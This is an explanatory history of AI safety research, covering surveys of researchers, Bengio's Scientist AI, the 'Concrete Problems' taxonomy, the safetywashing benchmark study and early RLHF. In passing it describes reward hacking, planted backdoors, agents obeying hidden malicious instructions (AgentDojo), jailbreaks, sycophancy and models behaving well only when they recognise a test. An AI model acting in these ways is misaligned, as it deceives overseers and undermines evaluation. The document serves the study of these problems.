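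When journalists asked the pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, for a second opinion, all three played down the danger. According to the same researcher, they had spent years as underdogs, their methods had just begun to work, and they did not welcome the suggestion that success might be a problem. Andrew Ng, another prominent figure, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio soon came to think the concern was valid and worth a few people's time, but less pressing than other problems.

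By 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on the subject at a leading machine learning conference had helped turn most of the mockery into politeness. The researcher remembers telling strangers at conferences that AI safety meant trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that this was cool and then describe their own work on computer vision. Safety had become respectable, but they saw no connection to their own work. This account comes from one committed participant, and the other people in these conversations might remember them differently.

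### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers to learn what they thought of the arguments. Of these, 92 were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The interviewees were mostly young academics, with a median age of about 30. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, they were paid for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The recruiting email did not mention AI safety, so it did not openly select for people who cared about it. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

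The central question was whether highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation. Yet 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Common objections included the following:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the ordinary course of developing AI.
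- Companies will test their systems and catch failures before release.
- Designers will not choose an objective that leads to dangerous behaviour.
- People are imperfectly aligned with one another too, and society copes.

The second objection is an empirical prediction about companies, so arguments about optimisation cannot settle it. The third works only if a designer can recognise a dangerous objective in advance, which Russell denies.

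Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that very general AI would eventually arrive, and those who doubted this rarely accepted the arguments about its dangers. Specialists in computer vision and language were more sceptical than specialists in reinforcement learning, who regularly deal with reward functions that produce unintended behaviour. Academics at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, but the analysis tested many such relationships without correcting for those that would appear by chance.

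Few researchers who accepted the argument wanted to work on alignment. Of 55 people with a recorded answer about doing alignment research, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. The other 42 tended to say that alignment wasn't their problem, that they lacked the right skills, or that they wanted to see examples in current systems.

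Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Oddly, none of that 15 per cent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

These figures are impressive for an hour's conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people were reporting their own changes to the person who had tried to persuade them. The interviewer also tended to skip the question about alignment research with people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest. One person categorized most of the answers and knew who had given them.

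### Which introductions researchers liked

In the follow-up study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 researchers assessed eight short introductions to AI safety. The participants came from a random selection of authors at three leading conferences. They used seven-point scales to rate how much they liked and agreed with each text or talk, and how informative it was.

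| Overall place | Author | Position in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning researcher | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates, on the interviews | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, language researcher | 1st |
| 4 | John Schulman, reinforcement learning researcher | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | 1st |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a foundation | 4th |
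| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | 3rd |

Participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. The two lowest-rated pieces were favourites among effective altruists, whose own taste would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing material for colleagues.

The ranking is less precise than it looks. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, and a reader of the study calculated that a gap that large would appear 29 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them, so the study cannot separate the effect of a text's quality from the effects of its author's reputation and the pieces read before it. The well-liked pieces were also less direct about extinction, so researchers may have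 been rating how comfortable the message was. A field-builder who chose texts by this ranking could recruit people to a milder cause than preventing extinction.

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how to influence AI researchers, draws on research into public opinion to explain why direct argument often fails. Trying to give people new beliefs works poorly on those who know a subject well. Framing, which changes the weight people give to beliefs they already hold, works better on them. The essay therefore recommends dropping phrases such as "superintelligences taking over the world" and offering researchers ordinary reasons to switch, such as good pay, less competition and problems that need little computing power. It repeats an estimate that 49 hours of other AI research take place for every hour of safety research. If that is right, other researchers could almost double the hours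 spent on safety by giving it 2 per cent of their time. But the interviewees pointed out that an hour from somebody who has no research question to work on adds little.

### Agreement without a change of research

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey, and 68 per cent thought AI safety should have a higher priority. In a similar 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, 47 per cent thought so. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

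| Year of survey | People who took part | Share wanting more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

A change of definition may explain part of the first jump. The 2016 survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risk. Zhang and colleagues defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. However, AI Impacts kept closer to its original wording in 2022 and got almost the same result, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

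The figures then stayed level, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. ChatGPT may still have changed some researchers' minds. The question was whether safety deserved more priority than it had at the time, and safety research was growing, so someone who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted considerably more of it in the second. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so even the newest results cannot reflect what researchers learned from later models.

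None of these questions were about what respondents would do themselves. In the 2019 survey, only 15 per cent described themselves as very familiar with AI safety, a category meant for those who had worked on it. Zhang and colleagues did ask about personal action on military work, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to build lethal autonomous weapons. Refusing a particular project is a clear act, but a researcher who wants safety to have more priority can reasonably expect somebody else to do the work.

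The 2023 survey came closest to measuring this gap. AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think working on it was more valuable at that time than working on other problems. They also tended to rate it as harder, which may be part of the reason.

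### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told reporters that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One reason was that identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing their weights, which human brains cannot do. He had come to suspect that digital intelligence might be a better kind of intelligence than ours.

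Bengio had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He explained that ChatGPT had made him revise his expectations, and that human-level AI might now be a few years to a couple of decades away. Later that May both men signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had avoided such blunt language in order to keep the support of people like Bengio and Hinton.

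Hinton was 75 and did not start a new research programme, but Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. The non-profit laboratory in Montreal started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors and aims to develop what he calls Scientist AI. This system would have no goals of its own, unlike the agents most companies are building, which pursue goals by acting in the world. It would form theories to explain the available data and use them to answer questions with calibrated probabilities.

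One proposed use is as a guardrail on somebody else's agent. Before the agent takes an action a, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, given the data D, by averaging over its theories T:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{T} P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

If theories with a combined probability of 97 per cent imply that an action is harmless, and another theory with a probability of 3 per cent implies certain disaster, the estimated risk of disaster is 3 per cent. A guardrail with a risk limit of one in a thousand would block the action, while a system that relied only on its best theory would allow it.

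Like Russell, Bengio bases safety on uncertainty. But Russell's machine is uncertain about what people want and acts on their behalf, whereas Bengio's is uncertain about the world and is not supposed to act at all. The plan is open to a version of Carey's objection, because a theory that the system never considers has no weight in the average. It also depends on whether a large network can be trained to report honest probabilities without acquiring goals, and on whether a company will let the guardrail stop a profitable agent. The approach was still a research plan when Bengio and his colleagues described it in a paper in early 2025.

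Bengio is the clearest case of an established researcher who was persuaded and then changed his own work. He was also one of the most cited scientists in the world, with a secure post and donors ready to fund a laboratory. Changing direction would be harder for an equally persuaded doctoral student, who would still need a supervisor, a benchmark and a paper for the next conference.

### Arguments or capable systems?

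Both men had known the basic case for concern since at least the mid-2010s, when journalists were asking them about it. Hinton had a newer argument, about copies of a network sharing their weights, but it concerned how capable machines could become rather than what capable machines would do. The other change was that by 2023 language models could hold a conversation, explain a joke and write working code. On this evidence, the letters and conferences did little, and the field would have become concerned anyway once the systems were good enough.

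LeCun's example shows that the systems alone were not enough to persuade researchers. He had heard the same arguments and seen the same models, and he remained dismissive, largely because he doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence. The argument for concern is that if machines become much more capable than people while pursuing badly specified objectives, the result could be catastrophic. ChatGPT persuaded Bengio that this condition might be met within his own or his children's lifetime, and Hinton reached the same view partly through his argument about shared weights. Both relied on arguments that others had been making for years to understand what would follow, since they could not learn this from the models or from Hinton's argument. The 2022 interviews fit this explanation, since people who thought that general AI would never arrive were seldom persuaded by arguments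 about its dangers.

The surveys also suggest that the systems were not the only cause, because support for more safety research had risen by 2019, when few researchers expected anything like ChatGPT. Letters, books and conferences may have caused this early rise, but so may ordinary experience with unreliable and biased models, and the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

Early persuasion also had some effect through institutions, though not always the intended one. The 2015 grants paid academics to study how machines could learn human preferences before there was much other money for it. But two attendees of the Puerto Rico conference, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI that December, and DeepMind's founders kept building more capable systems. Someone convinced that AI will be powerful and dangerous may conclude that careful people should build it first.

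In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Critics had usually dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher and Russell as a practitioner of an outdated kind of AI, but they could not say either of the letter's signatories, who had worked with the systems they were worried about. As employees, they also risked more than an academic who signed the Asilomar principles. The letter's title, however, refers to the speed of development. A company could slow down without changing the objectives it trains its models to pursue, and its researchers would still need to know what to work on in the extra time.

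## Restating safety as machine learning problems and benchmarks

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said they would need a specific research question before they could work on alignment. Other researchers had been writing such questions since 2016. They looked for safety problems they could study with existing machine learning methods, preferably with a numerical score to show progress. This requires much less of an ordinary research group than Russell's plan to rebuild the foundations of AI. But a group may raise its safety score without making anything safer.

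### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought public discussion of superintelligence had become needlessly speculative, and wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

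| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves something out | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
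| Safe exploration | The machine learns by trial and error | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Use its office routine on a factory floor |

Philosophers had long worried that a machine might pursue one goal and disregard everything else. Amodei and colleagues reduced this to a question about a robot carrying a box across a room: will it spare a vase that nobody mentioned? One approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the room:

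$$R'(s_t) = R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here d measures how far the current state of the room differs from its starting state, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses one point per step. The route through the vase takes five steps and the route around it takes seven, so without a penalty the robot scores 5 if it breaks the vase and 3 if it takes the detour. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 1, any λ above 2 makes the detour better.

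A penalty for changes to the room also gives the robot a reason to stop someone from drinking her coffee, since that changes the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing may be dangerous if the robot is holding a heavy box, and the designer still has to decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

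Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely its actions control the future. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it. A robot under this penalty might also break the vase immediately to remove the option of breaking it later.

These failures are useful to a student, who can invent a new distance measure, simulate rooms full of obstacles and count the vases left unbroken. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made this easier with a set of small test environments for several of the problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which the agent has to cross the board without leaving it in an irreversible state. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned to maximise the reward they received, but failed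 the tests in which that reward omitted part of what the designer wanted. Another group made some progress on side effects by having the agent treat its stated reward as incomplete.

The problems of side effects and reward hacking restate Russell's objection to fixed objectives. Amodei and colleagues also listed assistance games and uncertainty about the reward among the possible remedies, although they thought practical systems were a long way off. But researchers could work on any of the five problems without accepting Russell's conclusion, which made the list easier to adopt than his programme. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures, so some people working on them could become safety researchers without changing their work.

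### A longer list for larger models

By 2021 the most impressive systems were large language models, which have no vases to knock over. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, wrote a new list for them. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the first. They divided the subject into four areas:

- robustness, or withstanding attacks and rare events
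- monitoring, or detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour
- alignment, or building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that monitoring and systemic effects widened the earlier list. A typical monitoring problem is detecting backdoors. An attacker might train a face-recognition system to work normally but open the door to any visitor wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A researcher can plant such a backdoor in a model and test whether a colleague's method finds it.

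Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that research on attacks against image classifiers had settled on too narrow a test. Most of it allowed the attacker to make only tiny changes to each picture, a limit that real attackers don't face. Someone writing malware, for example, needs the program to get past the detector and doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless one.

Hendrycks and colleagues' list includes a reply to people who expect researchers to solve safety problems in the ordinary course of developing AI. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that designers make about three-quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They add that solutions need time as well as expert scrutiny, and give the example of a flawed proof of the four colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for years. They also doubt that competition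 will produce safe designs, citing the shortcuts Boeing took on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival and the two crashes that killed 346 people.

They also favoured problems that more capable models would make worse, or that would otherwise become harder during the decade. If a bigger model will fix a fault anyway, safety researchers can spend their time elsewhere.

### Using the methods that work

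In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside defended this strategy in a series of essays called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They argued that researchers who need to solve a problem have to use whichever paradigm turns out to work, even if they prefer another. In the 1980s many very able researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory. They did not solve it, and deep learning later overtook their methods. Hendrycks and Woodside compare such work to starting to build a mail-delivery robot by studying differential geometry.

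Hendrycks and Woodside see deep learning as mostly engineering, with theories that give engineers little guidance. They therefore argue that safety researchers should run experiments on deep networks, and should begin by defining a good metric. Automatic scores are faster and cheaper than human judges, who also disagree with one another, and are sensitive enough to show small improvements that add up. The test problem should also be a "microcosm", a simpler version of the real problem that is similar enough for the findings to carry over, like a wind tunnel for testing a racing bicycle. Hendrycks and Woodside doubt that some gridworlds meet this standard.

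Hendrycks and Woodside also asked which kinds of work survive when the field changes direction. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have built a lasting dataset or trained students who had since become professors, but could hardly have invented a technique that researchers still used in 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside thought reinforcement learning was about to go through a similar change, and in a sense it did. Companies now apply it to large language models, which have little in common with the small agents of 2017, although they still use some of the old algorithms, such as PPO.

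They also require safety research to avoid capabilities externalities, which are increases in the general power of AI systems that result from work meant to make them safer. For example, teaching a model to check its own reasoning may reduce how often it tells people false things, but it will probably also make it better at writing malware. Some safety researchers have improved capabilities on purpose, expecting to need stronger systems for a later safety project. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that deep learning is too unpredictable for such a plan to be reliable. The best-known dispute of this kind is about the side effects of learning from human feedback.

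On this account, Russell's programme looks like computer vision in the 1980s, with elegant mathematics about small problems that the field may bypass. His forecast that AI would return to logic and probability has so far failed, which supports his critics. But they are arguing about methods, while Russell mainly objects to the field's goals. A safety benchmark is itself a fixed objective, and people competing for a high score will tend to find what it leaves out. AssistanceZero uses deep learning to solve a problem posed in Russell's terms, so a researcher can accept the dominant method and still question the objective.

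### Rating research by who would do it anyway

Two years before those essays, Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, asked a related question, whether more work in a given area would reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He scored ten existing areas out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is the likely effect of new results, including results that people with no interest in safety will use. Educational value is what a safety-minded researcher would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought was needed.

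| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and (forecast) 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
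| Agent foundations (theory of rational agents) | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Learning preferences | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |

Critch gave his lowest marks for helpfulness to robustness, which both problem lists promote, and to preference learning, which is central to Russell's plan. He argued that companies will fund this research anyway, because they need products that are reliable and fit their customers' preferences. Extra progress would mostly let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He did think people could learn from robustness research, because society will repeat risky operations so often. If people hand a million tasks to AI systems, each task must have about a 99.99994 per cent chance of being safe for there to be even a 55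 per cent chance that all of them are.

Critch preferred research that prepares the way for regulation. A company can more easily dismiss a demand for fair or accountable systems as unreasonable if nobody knows how to build them. Computer scientists can make such demands harder to dismiss by publishing partial solutions in advance.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, disagreed in the comments. He thought Critch was assuming that companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Christiano found it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose reliability and speed both start at 50 and rise by 5 points a year, and safety research adds 10 points to reliability at the start. If companies release the product when reliability reaches 75, the research moves the release from year five to year three, and the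 product is no more reliable. If they wait until the two scores add up to 150, the release moves only from year five to year four, and reliability at release rises from 75 to 80.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Whether it does is an empirical question about companies, and neither man offered data.

Christiano and Critch disagreed more deeply about where the danger lies. Christiano argued that AI systems much more competent than people might do things nobody wants, and that alignment research makes this less likely by giving developers control over what their systems try to do. People could then use those systems through existing institutions, such as firms and governments. Critch thought most plans of this kind overlooked what happens when many people and many AI systems interact. Giving everyone a more powerful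 assistant might make society less stable, even if every assistant did exactly what its owner wanted. Christiano suspected that their ratings differed because they estimated the size of these risks differently.

Other readers disputed the link between research and regulation. Rohin Shah pointed out that a regulator's demands will usually be vague, for example that a chatbot should not deceive people into thinking it is human. To comply, a company would need to train the system on examples of what the rule means and make sure it behaves the same way in new situations, which requires the two areas Critch rated lowest. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, thought oversight did not have to wait for computer scientists. Regulators already make such companies document how they develop and test their products, and could require the same of AI companies now.

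Critch called the ratings entirely subjective. They make disagreements easy to see but can't resolve them, because nobody can check whether robustness deserves a 1 or a 6. Hendrycks wanted a test that depended less on judgement.

### Measuring whether a benchmark measures safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), based on an idea from Hendrycks, examined benchmarks that other researchers were already using as evidence of safety. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety. If more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model.

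The group first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and put them all on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. If B_ij is the standardised result of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight for that benchmark, the model's capability score is

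$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

This one number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the results. The group then ranked the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to compare the two rankings. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

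The following example uses the real capability scores of six of the models, but the two safety tests and all their scores are invented.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Invented test A (rank) | d² | Invented test B (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 62 (2) | 1 | 55 (6) | 25 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 66 (1) | 1 | 70 (3) | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 48 (3) | 0 | 81 (2) | 1 |
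| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 41 (5) | 1 | 90 (1) | 9 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | −4.07 (5) | 43 (4) | 1 | 62 (4) | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (6) | 30 (6) | 0 | 58 (5) | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 38 |

With six models, n(n² − 1) is 210. Test A's correlation with the capability ranking is 1 − 24/210, or 89 per cent, so its results add little to that ranking. Test B's correlation is 1 − 228/210, or −9 per cent, so it measures something other than general ability.

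Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent.

### Which benchmarks passed

By this standard, about half of the safety benchmarks failed. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

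| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
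| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for making biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which capable models can do. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and tendency, but warn against relying on it without measuring. The study's criticism extended to Hendrycks's own work, since he had helped to create ETHICS, though he had also helped to create MACHIAVELLI and WMDP.

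WMDP passes because it tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that have less of it. Capability predicts its results almost as well as it predicts those of QuALITY, but more capable models tend to score worse on WMDP. A company can't use it to make a bigger model look safer, but could improve its score by releasing a less capable model.

How answers are scored can matter as much as which questions are asked. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation fell to 32.8 per cent if the judge counted only truthfulness, which rewards a model for saying "I have no comment". It rose to 72.9 per cent if the answers also had to be informative.

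Calibration gives a clearer example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, the score splits into two parts:

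$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. An overconfident model that is always certain but right 92 per cent of the time gets a better, lower score of 0.0064 + 0.0736 = 0.08. Across chat models, the Brier score on a general knowledge test had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent, although this rose to 47.9 per cent on a test of physical common sense, above the group's threshold.

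### Objections and later competitions

The precise figures are somewhat uncertain. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±39 per cent one time in twenty. These models were also not independent, since eight were versions of Qwen-1.5. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33.2 per cent is therefore compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one.

A ranking also can't show an improvement that all models share. If a new training method raised every model's TruthfulQA score by ten points, every model would avoid more misconceptions, but the correlation between score and capability would stay the same. A high correlation therefore shows only that a company could have gained its points through capability.

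Researchers in scalable oversight have a further defence. They use QuALITY to test whether a method helps a weak judge supervise a stronger model, and they can hold both models fixed while they compare methods, so it doesn't matter that stronger models score higher. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers stop following such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported results on part of the bias benchmark BBQ as evidence that its Gemma models were safe. BBQ includes that part only as a comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. This shows that the danger is real, but it is more an argument against careless reporting than against the experiments.

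Correlations can also change as models grow. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize invited submissions of tasks on which larger language models did worse, and eleven won prizes. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested still larger models on these tasks and found that performance on six of the tasks eventually began to improve again. The models in the safetywashing study are small by the standards of 2026, so a benchmark that passed then may not pass now. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

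The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, later ran a competition called SafeBench, with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. The winners, announced in 2025, included AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and Cybench, which tests models on hacking exercises. AgentDojo gives researchers a safety problem to work on. Cybench helps companies and governments detect dangerous hacking abilities early, but a group that tried to raise its models' scores on it would be making them better at hacking.

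Tests of what a model tends to do can also mislead because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not yet as well as people could. This is less of a problem for tests of knowledge like ETHICS, because a model can't fake knowledge it doesn't have, but those are mostly the benchmarks that failed.

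## Learning from human feedback

Companies have adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) far more widely than assistance games or any safety benchmark. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human judgments, scores highly. Safety researchers developed the modern version in 2017, and within six years OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were using it to prepare their chatbots for release. People who worry about advanced AI still disagree about whether this was a success.

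### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It would be hard for her to write a reward function that turns the positions and speeds of the robot's joints into a number that is highest for a good backflip. She can't easily demonstrate the backflip either, because the robot's body is so different from hers. But she can watch two short clips of the robot and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

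Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such choices. The six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their method runs three processes at once:

- The robot's program acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward.
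- A person compares two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
- A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices and supplies the reward.

Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. The reward model provided most of the feedback instead, so people judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did.

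The reward model gives each clip a score r. From the scores of two clips, A and B, it predicts the probability that a person will prefer A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice.

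Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A at 1 and B at 2, but the person prefers A. The model had given that choice a probability of only 27 per cent. Each training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. If the step size is 1, the first step moves each score by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and the second by 0.39:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted probability of preferring A | Loss |
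|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After one step | 1.73 | 1.27 | 61% | 0.49 |
| After two steps | 2.12 | 0.88 | 77% | 0.26 |

Training adjusts the two scores by changing the network's parameters, so clips that resemble A tend to score higher as well. This is how a few hundred comparisons can guide behaviour that nobody has judged. A person's mistakes spread to similar clips in the same way. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that one choice in ten was random, which keeps the predicted probability that a person will prefer a given clip from exceeding 95 per cent.

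### The backflip and the endless rally

The group first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

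The researchers then trained the backflip, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They made these comparisons themselves, but contractors had made most of the earlier ones. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing. The price mattered because, as Christiano later recalled, most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI systems with expensive human judgments.

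People needed to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they made all their comparisons at the beginning, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The early comparisons had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program maximised that part.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano's team tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results were not promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. A bigger team at OpenAI, initially led by Geoffrey Irving, finished its first language project in 2019 and then applied the method to summarising text. Colleagues later used it in a commercial product.

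GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. That is a different task from following instructions, so it might respond to a question with a list of further questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. The training had three steps:

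1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs as in the backflip experiment.
3. The algorithm PPO trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

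A language model could raise its score in the third step by producing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. To discourage this, the group subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The reward for giving answer y to prompt x was

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

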